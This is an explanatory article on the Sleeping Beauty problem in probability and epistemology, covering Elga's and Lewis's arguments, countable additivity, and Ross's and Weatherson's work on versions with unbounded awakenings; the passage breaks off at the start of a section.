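# Hypersleeping Beauty: infinitely many awakenings, thirdism and countable additivity

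## What are the Sleeping Beauty problem and countable additivity?

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in epistemology and probability theory about how confident a person should be about the outcome of a coin toss when she cannot tell whether she has already woken once and forgotten it. Countable additivity is a standard axiom of probability that governs how the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up. The original puzzle contains only three possibilities, so the axiom does not affect it. In 2010, the philosopher Jacob Ross argued that the reasoning behind the most popular answer conflicts with the axiom in versions of the puzzle with no upper limit on the number of awakenings.

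### The two-awakening story

Elga (2000) gave the puzzle its standard form in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. In the usual telling, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on both Monday and Tuesday. After each waking, they give her a drug that makes her forget it and returns her beliefs to their state just before the experiment, so a Tuesday awakening feels to her exactly like a Monday one. Beauty knows all this in advance and reasons flawlessly. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

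Elga credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who learned of such examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had also discussed the case in a 1997 paper on decisions under imperfect memory. They gave reasons for two different answers and did not choose between them.

Those two answers are 1/2 and 1/3, and philosophers call their defenders halfers and thirders. Each answer is a value for Beauty's credence in heads. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). It differs from objective chance, which is the probability that the physical set-up gives to an outcome, regardless of what anyone believes. The objective chance that a fair coin lands heads is 1/2. On Sunday Beauty knows that chance and has no other information about the toss, so her credence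 in heads is also 1/2. Everyone in the debate accepts this, but they disagree about whether her credence should change when she wakes.

The question is hard because Beauty, on waking, is unsure both how the coin landed, which is a fact about the world, and what day it is. Someone could know the whole history of the experiment, including the result of the toss and the date of every awakening, and still not know whether today is Monday. The claim "today is Monday" can be true at one time and false at another in the same world. Philosophers call such a claim a centered proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) formally defines a centered world as a possible world together with a time and an individual in it, and a centered proposition as a set of centered worlds.

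An example from the philosopher John Perry shows why such claims matter. A professor wants to be on time for a meeting and correctly believes that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting still in his office, and then he jumps up. He has learned nothing new about the schedule, but he has come to believe that the meeting starts now.

### Elga's argument for one-third

A quick argument for 1/3 appeals to frequencies. Over 100 runs of the experiment, Beauty will wake about 150 times, and about 50 of those awakenings will follow heads. Thirders say that her credence in heads at each awakening should match this frequency of about a third. Halfers reply that one should count tosses, half of which land heads, and that waking Beauty twice after tails does not change how the coin fell.

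Elga's main argument avoids the dispute over what to count. When Beauty wakes, she knows that she is in one of three situations:

- H1: the coin lands heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin lands tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday.

Heads and Tuesday is left out because she would be asleep then. Let P be the credences she ought to have on waking. Elga argues that P(H1) = P(T1) and P(T1) = P(T2).

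Take P(H1) = P(T1), the claim that heads-and-Monday is exactly as likely as tails-and-Monday. The researchers must wake Beauty on Monday however the coin lands, so they have no need to toss it beforehand. They could wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep, and toss the coin that night to settle whether to wake her again. Elga holds that the timing of the toss should make no difference to her credence in heads, so he supposes that they toss late and that Beauty knows it. Now imagine that, after waking, she learns that it is Monday. Her credence in heads has become a credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads, and Elga says that this should be 1/2. What she ought to believe after learning that it is Monday should equal her present credence in heads conditional on its being Monday. In symbols,

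P(H1) / (P(H1) + P(T1)) = 1/2,

and this holds only if P(H1) and P(T1) are equal.

Elga argues for P(T1) = P(T2) by supposing instead that Beauty learns that the coin landed tails. She is then in either Monday's awakening or Tuesday's. She cannot tell them apart, and they belong to the same world, so no fact about how the experiment went can favor one over the other. Elga concludes that she should give them equal credence. He calls the principle behind this step a "highly restricted" principle of indifference because it covers only indistinguishable positions within a single world. It does not require anyone to treat heads and tails as equally likely merely for lack of evidence. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the principle is indifference within a hypothesis, where a hypothesis is one possible outcome of the random process that fixes how many times Beauty wakes. She gives equal credence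 to each of the indistinguishable awakenings that occur under the same hypothesis.

Together, the two equalities give P(H1) = P(T1) = P(T2). The three credences must sum to 1, so each is 1/3. H1 is the only situation in which the coin lands heads, so Beauty's credence in heads is 1/3.

Elga acknowledges that this result is odd. Beauty's credence falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she was already certain that she would wake on Monday and could have known what waking would be like. By Elga's definition, new information is evidence that rules out a possible world, and she has received none. He explains the change by saying that her position in time has become relevant to how the coin landed. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. She gives Monday a credence of 2/3 and Tuesday 1/3, so her overall credence in heads is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3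 × 0 = 1/3. Other thirders say that she does learn something on waking, namely that she is awake now, when she might have been asleep.

### Lewis's argument for one-half

Elga had drawn on David Lewis's work on belief about one's own position, but Lewis replied in 2001 in defense of 1/2. He argued that only new and relevant evidence should change a credence. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2. When she wakes, she learns that she is in H1, T1 or T2, but Lewis held that this has no bearing on how the coin lands, since she was going to wake at least once either way. He concluded that her credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

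Lewis accepted that the two tails awakenings deserve equal credence, so he had to reject Elga's other equality. On his view, P(H1) is 1/2, while P(T1) and P(T2) are 1/4 each. If the researchers then tell Beauty that it is Monday, she eliminates T2, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. If they wait until Monday night to toss the coin, she is two-thirds confident that a fair coin they have not yet tossed will land heads. Lewis accepted this too. He thought that learning it is Monday gives Beauty evidence about the future, because it tells her that she is not yet in it, so she need not match her credence to the chance.

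Many people find that hard to believe. Winkler's survey for mathematicians, *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017), calls it "a hard position to maintain". Some halfers, known as double halfers, keep the waking credence of 1/2 and say that it should stay at 1/2 when Beauty learns that it is Monday. This means she can no longer update on the day in the usual way, by ruling out the possibilities her evidence excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

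| View | H1 | T1 | T2 | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer (Lewis) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Philosophers still disagree about the answer. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, grants that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3, but argues that she should still have a credence of 1/2, because the most accurate way available to her of updating her Sunday beliefs gives that result. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, replies that Schwarz's calculation works only if the researchers erase Beauty's memory after tails but not after heads, and that the same rule gives 3/7 when applied to the story as Elga words it. Ackermans also says that most published writers on the problem are thirders.

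### Finite and countable additivity

Everything so far has needed only the simplest rule for adding probabilities. If two claims A and B cannot both be true, then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Applying the rule repeatedly extends it to any finite number of exclusive claims. This is called finite additivity, and Elga used it when he said that the credences in H1, T1 and T2 sum to 1.

No number of repetitions, however, takes the rule from finitely many claims to infinitely many. For that, probability theory needs a separate axiom. Take an endless list of claims A1, A2, A3 and so on, no two of which can be true together. Countable additivity is the axiom that

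P(A1 or A2 or A3 or …) = P(A1) + P(A2) + P(A3) + …

The sum on the right is the limit that the running totals approach as one adds more terms. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. The chance that this happens on the first toss is 1/2, on the second 1/4, on the third 1/8, and in general 1/2^n on toss n. The running totals 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on approach 1.

A set of possibilities is "countable" if one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. The whole numbers are countable, but the points on a line are not. Émile Borel brought countable additivity into probability theory in 1909, and Andrei Kolmogorov included it in the axioms he published in 1933, which are still the standard ones. Kenny Easwaran notes in *Why Countable Additivity?* that Kolmogorov endorsed adding up countable collections but not larger ones. Mathematicians rely on the axiom to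 prove many limit theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, it is controversial whether rational credences must also obey it.

Finite additivity already implies half of countable additivity. The claim "A1 or A2 or A3 or …" is at least as probable as the claim that one of the first n is true, for any n, so its probability can't be smaller than the infinite sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity adds that it can't be larger. Someone whose credences are finitely but not countably additive can therefore violate the axiom only by giving the whole disjunction more credence than the sum of her credences in its parts.

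### De Finetti's lottery

The standard example of such a departure comes from the Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, who held that probability is only degree of belief. He considered a whole number "chosen at random", with every number equally likely. Later writers turned this into a lottery, though de Finetti himself may never have put it that way, according to *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a University of Pittsburgh course text. Bartha's 2004 paper on the example describes a lottery with one ticket for each positive integer, in which exactly one ticket wins and each has the same subjective probability of winning.

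Suppose first that every ticket gets the same credence c, and that c is greater than 0. The credences then sum to infinity, but the credence that some ticket wins can be no more than 1. Finite additivity alone is enough to rule out every positive c. If c is one in a million, the first two million tickets have a combined credence of 2, and for any smaller positive c, some finite number of tickets will still have a combined credence above 1.

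That leaves c = 0. The sum is then 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0 because every running total is 0. But some ticket is certain to win, so the sum should be 1. Countable additivity therefore rules out zero as well, and with it any uniform credence over the tickets. A countably additive credence must favor some tickets over others and put nearly all of its weight on finitely many tickets, because the running totals must get arbitrarily close to 1 after finitely many steps. If ticket n gets 1/2^n, for example, the first seven tickets share more than 99% of the credence.

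Zero credence in each ticket violates countable additivity only because the tickets are numbered. The axiom applies only to possibilities that can be listed, and the points on a line cannot be. If a point is picked at random from a line one meter long, the axiom therefore allows every point to have probability 0. In both cases, probability 0 does not mean impossible, since some outcome with probability 0 is bound to happen.

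De Finetti kept the uniform credence and gave up countable additivity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* recounts. Finite additivity allows each ticket to have credence c = 0. Any finite set of tickets then has credence 0, but all the tickets together can still have credence 1, because finite additivity doesn't require the credence in an infinite set to equal the sum of the credences in its members.

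Such a credence can also be defined for infinite sets of tickets. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define the probability of a set of numbers as the limit of its share among the first n integers, as n grows. The share of even numbers approaches 1/2, so the even tickets get 1/2, and the multiples of ten likewise get 1/10. A single ticket has a share of 1/n, which shrinks toward 0. If two sets have no member in common, their shares add, so the rule is finitely additive. It is not countably additive, because the single tickets get 0 each and the whole lottery gets 1.

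The rule leaves some sets without a probability. For example, the share of numbers that begin with the digit 1 never approaches a limit. It is 1/9 among the numbers from 1 to 99, rises to about 5/9 by 199, and is back at 1/9 by 999. Mathematicians have proved that one can extend the rule to every set of whole numbers and keep it finitely additive, but there are many ways to do so, and they give different probabilities to sets like this one.

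The same notes also define conditional probabilities by comparing shares. Given that the winner is one of the first ten tickets, each of those ten has the same probability of winning, 1/10, even though its unconditional probability is 0.

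## How do unlimited awakenings bring thirdism into conflict with countable additivity?

Elga's argument concerns one coin and at most two awakenings. In *Sleeping Beauty, Countable Additivity, and Rational Dilemmas* (Philosophical Review, 2010), Jacob Ross asked what follows if the same reasoning holds for every experiment of this kind. He argued that it leads to a general rule for dividing credence among hypotheses, and that in some experiments no countably additive credences obey the rule. Ross kept both the rule and countable additivity, and concluded that in those experiments Beauty faces a rational dilemma, meaning that whatever she believes, she violates some requirement of rationality.

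### The Generalized Thirder Principle

Ross first generalizes the puzzle, in a definition that Weatherson (2013) quotes in full in *Ross on Sleeping Beauty*. A Sleeping Beauty problem is any case in which a fully rational agent wakes one or more times, cannot tell her awakenings apart, and wakes a number of times that depends on the outcome of a random process. She knows the objective chance of each hypothesis about that outcome and how many awakenings each would bring, but nothing else relevant. The problem is how she should divide her credence among the hypotheses when she first wakes, without knowing that it is the first time.

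Ross's rule for all such cases, the Generalized Thirder Principle, is that Beauty's credence in a hypothesis h when she wakes should be proportional to Ch(h) × N(h), where Ch(h) is the objective chance of h and N(h) is the number of awakenings it brings. In the original problem, this product is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for heads and 1/2 × 2 = 1 for tails, so tails should get twice the credence of heads, which makes her credence in heads 1/3. Weatherson adds a day, so that Beauty wakes three times after tails. The product is then 1/2 for heads and 3/2 for tails, and her credence in heads should be 1/4.

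The principle follows from Elga's two steps once they apply to any number of hypotheses. Let a be Beauty's credence, on waking, that this is her first awakening. Every hypothesis includes a first awakening, so the researchers could put off the random process until after it, just as they could toss Elga's coin on Monday night. If Beauty learned that this was her first awakening, her credence in each hypothesis should therefore equal its chance. It follows that

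P(first awakening and h) = a × Ch(h).

The other step is indifference within a hypothesis. If h brings N(h) awakenings, Beauty gives each of them the same credence as the first, which is a × Ch(h). Adding them up gives

P(h) = a × Ch(h) × N(h).

Since a is the same number for every hypothesis, her credences are proportional to Ch(h) × N(h).

Weatherson pictures the possibilities as a table with a row for each hypothesis and a column for each day. He calls the first step "vertical", because it compares hypotheses down the first column, and the second "horizontal", because it compares days along a row. He agrees with Ross that the usual reasons for these steps seem to work for two awakenings only if they work for any number. For example, Elga's argument for treating Monday and Tuesday alike after tails doesn't depend on there being just two days.

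### Other arguments that lead to the principle

According to Weatherson (2011), in *Stalnaker on Sleeping Beauty*, Ross derives the principle from the premises of many thirder arguments. Weatherson adds an argument drawn from Robert Stalnaker's work. Researchers wake a second character, Sleeping Ugly, on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands. He seems to have no reason to favor any of the four combinations of day and outcome, so he gives each a credence of 1/4. If Beauty should start from the same credences, she only has to rule out heads-and-Tuesday, when she would be asleep. The other three possibilities keep equal credence, so heads gets 1/3. In a longer experiment, Ugly wakes on every day that Beauty might wake. Beauty starts from his credences and rules out the days she would sleep through under each hypothesis. Her credence in each hypothesis is then proportional to its chance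 times the number of days she wakes under it.

Arguments about accuracy generalize in the same way. McCutcheon, in *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings*, measures how surprised Beauty would be to learn the truth. Someone with credence p in a claim gains −log₂ p bits of information on learning it, so a low credence in something true brings a large surprise. If every awakening counts, and Beauty has credence p in heads, her expected total surprise is

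−(1/2) log₂ p − 2 × (1/2) × log₂(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = 1/3. The factor of 2 is there because she is surprised twice after tails. With more hypotheses, each one's surprise carries the weight Ch(h) × N(h), and the total is smallest when her credences are proportional to those weights. Ross's name for the assumption that every awakening counts is Every Awakening Legitimacy. A halfer can reject it and count one awakening per run, in which case the minimum moves to 1/2.

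Weatherson had built an argument for one-third that was meant to avoid conflict with the axiom. Ross (2012), in *All roads lead to violations of countable additivity*, argued that it fails. Weatherson reads Ross as holding that the record so far gives some inductive reason to expect every argument for one-third to imply the principle.

### When the credences cannot sum to 1

The principle fixes only the proportions between credences. To get the credences themselves, Beauty needs a value of a that makes them sum to 1. If the hypotheses form an endless list, countable additivity requires that

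a × (Ch(1)N(1) + Ch(2)N(2) + Ch(3)N(3) + …) = 1.

The sum in parentheses is the expected number of awakenings, which is the average across hypotheses weighted by their chances. If it is finite, a is 1 divided by it. In the original problem the expected number is 1.5, so a is 2/3, which matches the thirder's credence that today is Monday. If the sum is infinite, no value of a makes the total 1, because any positive a makes it infinite and a = 0 makes it 0. The principle and countable additivity therefore conflict exactly when the expected number of awakenings is infinite.

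It takes more than an unlimited number of awakenings to bring this about. Suppose the researchers toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and wake Beauty n times if that takes n tosses. Hypothesis n has chance 1/2^n, and there is no ceiling on how often she might wake. But long runs of tails are so rare that the expected number of awakenings is

1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2.

So a is 1/2, and the thirder's credences in the first five hypotheses are 1/4, 1/4, 3/16, 1/8 and 5/64. The thirder's credences give more weight to longer experiments than the chances do, as a thirder would expect, but they still sum to 1 over the whole list, so this case doesn't conflict with countable additivity.

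In Ross's central example, the number of awakenings grows faster. The researchers toss the coin in the same way, but wake Beauty 2^n times if the first heads comes on toss n. Ross calls this case Sleeping Beauty in St. Petersburg, after an old paradox about a game whose prize doubles with every toss. Such cases are also nicknamed "Hypersleeping Beauty", though the origin of the nickname is unclear. Each extra toss before the first heads halves the chance and doubles the awakenings, so their product is always 1/2^n × 2^n = 1. The expected number of awakenings is therefore 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, although the number is finite under every hypothesis.

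Because the products are all equal, the Generalized Thirder Principle requires Beauty to be equally confident of every hypothesis. The hypotheses are then like the tickets in de Finetti's lottery, so she cannot obey both the principle and countable additivity. But the lottery's tickets are equally likely by stipulation, whereas Beauty knows that the chances of her hypotheses are unequal. Her Sunday credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are countably additive, and thirder reasoning replaces them with equal ones.

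Counting frequencies leads to the same conclusion. Over 1,024 runs, hypothesis 1 should come up about 512 times, for a total of about 1,024 awakenings. Hypothesis 2 should come up about 256 times, again with about 1,024 awakenings, and so on down to hypothesis 10, which should come up about once. Each of the ten accounts for roughly a tenth of the awakenings. Over a million runs, about twenty hypotheses should come up, each with roughly a twentieth of the awakenings. These shares keep shrinking toward zero as the runs continue, so a thirder who wants her credence in a hypothesis to match its long-run share of awakenings can't give it any positive credence.

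Thirder credences exist if the number of tosses has a limit, however high. Suppose the researchers stop after ten tosses, and wake Beauty 2^10 times if none has landed heads. For each of the eleven hypotheses, the chance multiplied by the number of awakenings is 1, so the thirder gives each a credence of 1/11. With a limit of 99 tosses, she gives each 1/100. As the limit rises, each credence falls toward 0, but the chance of heads on the first toss stays at 1/2.

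The LessWrong forum post *Breaking the SIA with an exponentially sleeping beauty* presents much the same case. ("SIA" is the self-indication assumption, a name for the general form of thirder reasoning.) It counts tails instead of tosses, so that k tails have chance 1/2^(k+1) and bring 2^k awakenings. It derives that every value of k must be equally probable, so the probabilities cannot sum to 1. A commenter explains how to run the experiment one toss at a time. The researchers wake Beauty once and then toss the coin. If it lands tails, they wake her once more and toss again. Further tails bring two more awakenings, then four, then eight, and so on until the first heads ends the experiment. Because the first awakening comes before any toss, Elga's reason for matching Beauty's credences to the chances, given that it is the first awakening, applies without any change to the story.

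The conflict doesn't depend on the products being equal, as they are in the St. Petersburg case. Suppose the chance of k awakenings is (6/π²)/k², so that the chances sum to 1. Multiplying by k gives products proportional to 1/k, so the thirder should be twice as confident of one awakening as of two, and three times as confident of one as of three. These products shrink as k grows, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no finite sum, because 1/3 and 1/4 add more than 1/2, the next four terms add more than 1/2 again, and so do the next eight. The expected number of awakenings is therefore infinite, and again no credences in these ratios can sum to 1. If the chances were instead proportional to 1/k³, the products would be proportional to 1/k², which have a finite sum, and the thirder's credences could sum to 1.

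### A thirder with only finite additivity

A thirder might respond as de Finetti did and keep only finite additivity. She can then have credences, but her credence in each hypothesis must be 0, whether or not the products are equal. For any finite set of hypotheses, a times the sum of their products can be no more than 1. In an infinite-expectation case, that sum grows without limit as more hypotheses are included, so a must be 0. The claim that some hypothesis is true still gets credence 1.

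Even then, she satisfies the principle only on one way of writing it. The manuscript version that Weatherson quotes is a ratio,

P(i) / P(j) = N(i)Ch(i) / N(j)Ch(j),

and if all her credences are 0 the left side is 0/0, which has no value. She can say that her credences are proportional to the products with a constant of zero, but zeros would be "proportional" to any other set of weights too. To preserve the comparisons, she needs conditional credences that do not come from dividing one unconditional credence by another, like those for the lottery tickets.

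Her beliefs in the St. Petersburg case are also extreme. The first nineteen hypotheses are the ones with a million awakenings or fewer. She gives each of them credence 0, so she also gives credence 0 to the claim that one of the nineteen is true. On waking, she therefore has credence 1 that the experiment will include more than a million awakenings. On Sunday she gave that a probability of 1 in 524,288. The same reasoning works for a billion or any other number. She also gives credence 0 to this being her first awakening, although she knows that she will have a first awakening.

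Giving each single hypothesis probability zero still leaves many questions unanswered. In the LessWrong post *The ultimate sleeping beauty problem*, by the user coscott, the researchers wake Beauty 3^n times if the first heads comes on toss n, and ask how probable it is that n is even. A halfer can add up the chances, 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. For a thirder, the products of chance and number of awakenings are now (3/2)^n, so each hypothesis outweighs the one before. If she adds the hypotheses in order, the share of the total that belongs to even n ends up swinging between values near 3/5, when the last n added is even, and near 2/5, when it is odd. A commenter proposed averaging out the swings, which gives 1/2. coscott objected that grouping the awakenings by coin toss was arbitrary, and that no such average exists if one counts them day by day. coscott saw no sensible answer for the thirder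 here, but did not take this as strong evidence against one-third in the original problem.

### What the halfer says

When a halfer wakes, her credence in a hypothesis equals its chance, however many awakenings it brings. In the St. Petersburg case, she gives hypothesis n a credence of 1/2^n and splits this equally among its 2^n awakenings, so each gets 1/2^n ÷ 2^n = 1/4^n.

| Hypothesis | Chance | Awakenings | Chance × awakenings | Halfer's credence in the hypothesis | Halfer's credence in each awakening |
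|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| n | 1/2^n | 2^n | 1 | 1/2^n | 1/4^n |

The halfer's credences in the hypotheses sum to 1. Her credences in the awakenings also sum to 1, because each of the 2^n awakenings under hypothesis n gets credence 1/4^n, for a total of 2^n × 1/4^n = 1/2^n. She therefore satisfies countable additivity even over centered propositions such as "heads first came on toss 3 and this is my fifth awakening", and she also respects indifference within each hypothesis.

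The halfer's answer has an implausible consequence here, as it did in the original puzzle. Her credence that this is her first awakening is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. If she follows Lewis and then learns that it is the first, her credence in hypothesis 1 rises to (1/4) / (1/3) = 3/4. The researchers may not have tossed the coin yet, so she would be three-quarters confident that a fair coin will land heads on its first toss, compared with two-thirds in Lewis's answer to the original puzzle. Still, all these credences are consistent with countable additivity, whereas the thirder has no countably additive credences available.

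### A hypothesis with infinitely many awakenings

Halfers do come into conflict with countable additivity if a single hypothesis brings infinitely many awakenings. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads, and every day forever if it lands tails. A halfer gives tails a credence of 1/2. She cannot divide this equally among the infinitely many tails awakenings without violating countable additivity, for the same reason that no uniform credence satisfies it in de Finetti's lottery.

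McCutcheon reports that Ross considered an unrestricted principle, Sleeping Beauty Indifference, which requires equal credence in all the awakenings that occur under a given hypothesis, even when there are infinitely many. Ross saw that this principle could weaken his argument. Someone could say that almost everyone in the debate accepts it and that it conflicts with countable additivity, so all sides should drop that axiom. The axiom's conflict with the Generalized Thirder Principle would then not be a problem for thirders in particular.

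Ross's first reply is that the halfer's conflict arises only if countable additivity covers centered propositions, because it comes from her credences in "tails, and today is day 1", "tails, and today is day 2" and so on. Her credences in the ordinary propositions, heads and tails, are each 1/2 and sum to 1. A halfer could therefore avoid the conflict by applying countable additivity only to ordinary propositions. That won't help a thirder in the St. Petersburg case, because "heads first came on toss n" is an ordinary proposition about a coin.

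But the forever case does not separate the two camps. A thirder who accepts only finite additivity would assign credence 0 to heads and 1 to tails, which also sum to 1, so she too would violate the axiom only over centered propositions. A conflict over ordinary propositions requires infinitely many hypotheses, each with a finite number of awakenings, as in Ross's example.

His other reply is to restrict the indifference principle to Finitistic Sleeping Beauty Indifference, which requires equal credence in a hypothesis's awakenings only if their number is finite. The derivation of the Generalized Thirder Principle for such hypotheses needs only this version. The restricted principle is also compatible with countable additivity on its own, since a halfer can always give each awakening credence Ch(h)/N(h). These credences add up to Ch(h) for each hypothesis, and the chances sum to 1. An opponent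 therefore can't dismiss Ross's conflict as a familiar problem about spreading credence evenly over infinitely many days.

The restriction does count against the Sleeping Ugly argument. If there is no limit on how often Beauty might wake, Ugly wakes every day forever under every hypothesis, and the argument requires him to spread his credence equally over all those days. He then violates countable additivity even when the chance of n awakenings is 1/2^n, a case in which Beauty's own thirder credences satisfy it.

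Elga's two steps have no such defect. Matching the chances at the first awakening is also compatible with countable additivity on its own, since Beauty could divide the rest of her credence unequally among the later awakenings and keep the total at 1. The conflict arises only when the two steps are combined. Ross traces the tension to the indifference step, and a thirder who wants to keep countable additivity could try to weaken that step, provided that she can still derive the answer of one-third for a single coin toss.

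## Can a thirder keep one-third without the general rule?

A thirder can weaken the indifference step by not assuming that Beauty's two tails awakenings are equally likely. Weatherson built such an argument in 2011. He had already objected, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), that principles of indifference usually confuse risk with uncertainty by treating ignorance of the odds as knowledge that the odds are even. In the 2011 paper he adds that a lack of reasons to treat things differently is not a reason to treat them alike. For example, a donor who can't afford a useful gift to each of thousands of equally good charities should pick one arbitrarily rather than treat them all alike by giving nothing.

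In the notation used earlier, where H1 is heads-and-Monday and T1 and T2 are the two tails awakenings, his premises are

P(H1) = P(T2) and P(H1) = P(T1).

The first replaces Elga's claim that the credences in T1 and T2 are equal, and the second is Elga's. Together they still make all three credences 1/3, so the equality of T1 and T2 follows from them.

### Looking back from Wednesday

For the new premise, Weatherson considers Wednesday, when the researchers wake Beauty for good. He assumes that her credence in heads should then return to 1/2. She remembers her most recent awakening and now knows that it was not a Monday awakening after tails, because after tails she would have woken again on Tuesday. What she learns on Wednesday therefore rules out only T1. If ruling out T1 brings her credence in heads to 1/2, she must have given H1 and T2 equal credence beforehand.

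The same reasoning raises a problem for halfers. With Lewis's credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, Beauty would have a credence of 2/3 in heads on Wednesday. To have a credence of 1/2 in heads both on waking and on Wednesday, she would have to give T1 zero credence, which Weatherson calls bizarre.

### The time traveler's film

His argument for the other premise depends on Stalnaker's account of belief. On that account, when Beauty wakes and thinks "it is Monday", her thought is about that particular awakening. She can't have the same thought on Sunday, because she can't yet pick out that awakening.

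Weatherson gives the thirder a way to argue that H1 and T1 are equal. On Sunday night, a time traveler shows Beauty a videotape of her Monday awakening and tells her that he made it on Monday. Weatherson supposes that this leaves her credence in heads at 1/2. Overnight she forgets the visit, so she wakes on Monday in the same position as in the original story. The only information she has lost since Sunday night is that this awakening is on Monday. Weatherson treats forgetting as learning in reverse, so her credence before forgetting should equal her later credence conditional on the forgotten information. So when she wakes, her credence in heads given that it is Monday is 1/2, which makes H1 and T1 equal.

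He thought that this reasoning didn't support the Generalized Thirder Principle. Ross replied in 2012 that it does, because the traveler could film other awakenings. In Three-Day Beauty, for example, heads brings one awakening, tails brings three, and the general rule gives heads 1/4. Suppose the traveler films Monday's awakening if the coin lands heads and Tuesday's if it lands tails, and explains this to Beauty after showing her the film. If her credence in heads stays at 1/2, the same steps give heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday equal credence. Other films do the same for heads-and-Monday and each of the remaining tails awakenings, so all four get 1/4.

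In general, the traveler films her first awakening if one hypothesis is true and her kth awakening if another is true. Her credences in those two awakenings must then be proportional to the chances of their hypotheses. If a is her credence that this is her first awakening, every awakening under h gets credence a × Ch(h), and the general rule follows. Indifference within a hypothesis now follows from the filming setup and is no longer needed as a premise.

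In 2013 Weatherson conceded that his film argument supports the general rule just as well as it supports his premise, and said that it supports neither. The argument requires that "on Sunday" Beauty can think about the filmed awakening and that her credence in heads is 1/2. Before the traveler arrives, only the second condition is clearly true. After she has seen the film, she can think about the awakening, but her credence in heads is open to dispute. Insisting on 1/2 then comes close to assuming the halfer's answer if she doesn't know which day the film shows, or the premise itself if she knows that it shows Monday.

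Ross's films have the same defect. A film that may show Tuesday may have been made after the toss, and whether it exists may depend on how the coin fell. Philosophers call such evidence inadmissible because it bears on an outcome other than through the outcome's chance, so someone who has it need not match her credence to the chance. Ross had not endorsed these premises, and Weatherson accepts that Ross was fair in attributing them to the 2011 paper. But an argument "too flawed to lead to anything" does little to show that every argument for one-third leads to the general rule.

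### First Day and Last Day

Weatherson still needed a sound argument for one-third. He restated what he wanted to prove as two principles for Sleeping Beauty problems in which every hypothesis brings at least one awakening:

- **First Day:** conditional on this being her first awakening, Beauty's credence in each hypothesis should equal its objective chance. He restricts this to problems in which at least one hypothesis brings exactly one awakening.
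- **Last Day:** conditional on this being her last awakening, her credence in each hypothesis should equal its objective chance.

With one or two awakenings, every awakening is a first or a last one, and the principles fix all three credences at 1/3. In Three-Day Beauty, they require equal credences in heads-and-Monday, tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Wednesday but don't constrain tails-and-Tuesday, so Beauty's credence in heads could be anything up to 1/3. Weatherson gives sample credences of 1/5 for heads and 1/5, 2/5 and 1/5 for the three tails days, but only to show that the principles don't entail the general rule. They don't exclude it either, since 1/4 for each awakening also satisfies both principles.

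Weatherson stops at three days, but the escape also works when the expected number of awakenings is infinite. Halve the numbers in the St. Petersburg case, so that Beauty wakes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on times, with chances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The product of chance and awakenings is now 1/2 for every hypothesis, so the general rule again demands equal credences that cannot sum to 1. These credences satisfy both of Weatherson's principles:

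| Awakenings | Chance | First awakening | Last awakening | Each one in between | Whole hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/7 | (the same one) | none | 2/7 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/7 | none | 2/7 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/14 | 1/14 | 1/28 | 3/14 |
| 8 | 1/16 | 1/28 | 1/28 | 1/168 | 3/28 |

Each later hypothesis gets half the credence of the one before. The first two together get 4/7 and the rest get 3/14 + 3/28 + 3/56 + … = 3/7, so the total is 1. The credences in the first awakenings are proportional to the chances, as First Day requires, and so are the credences in the last awakenings.

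This approach requires Beauty to have unequal credence in awakenings that she cannot tell apart. If she learned that she was in the experiment with four awakenings, she would think she was twice as likely to be in the first as in the second, even though nothing she sees or remembers favors the first and all four belong to the same possible world. The figures for the middle awakenings are also arbitrary. They could be smaller or larger, as long as their total over all the hypotheses stays below 1, and the credence in a single awakening could then be anything up to 1/3. A thirder who takes this approach therefore has hardly any answer to the longer versions of the puzzle, despite having a definite answer to the original.

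### Do the arguments stop at the first day?

Weatherson gives two new arguments for First Day and holds that neither leads to the general rule. But both support more than he wants.

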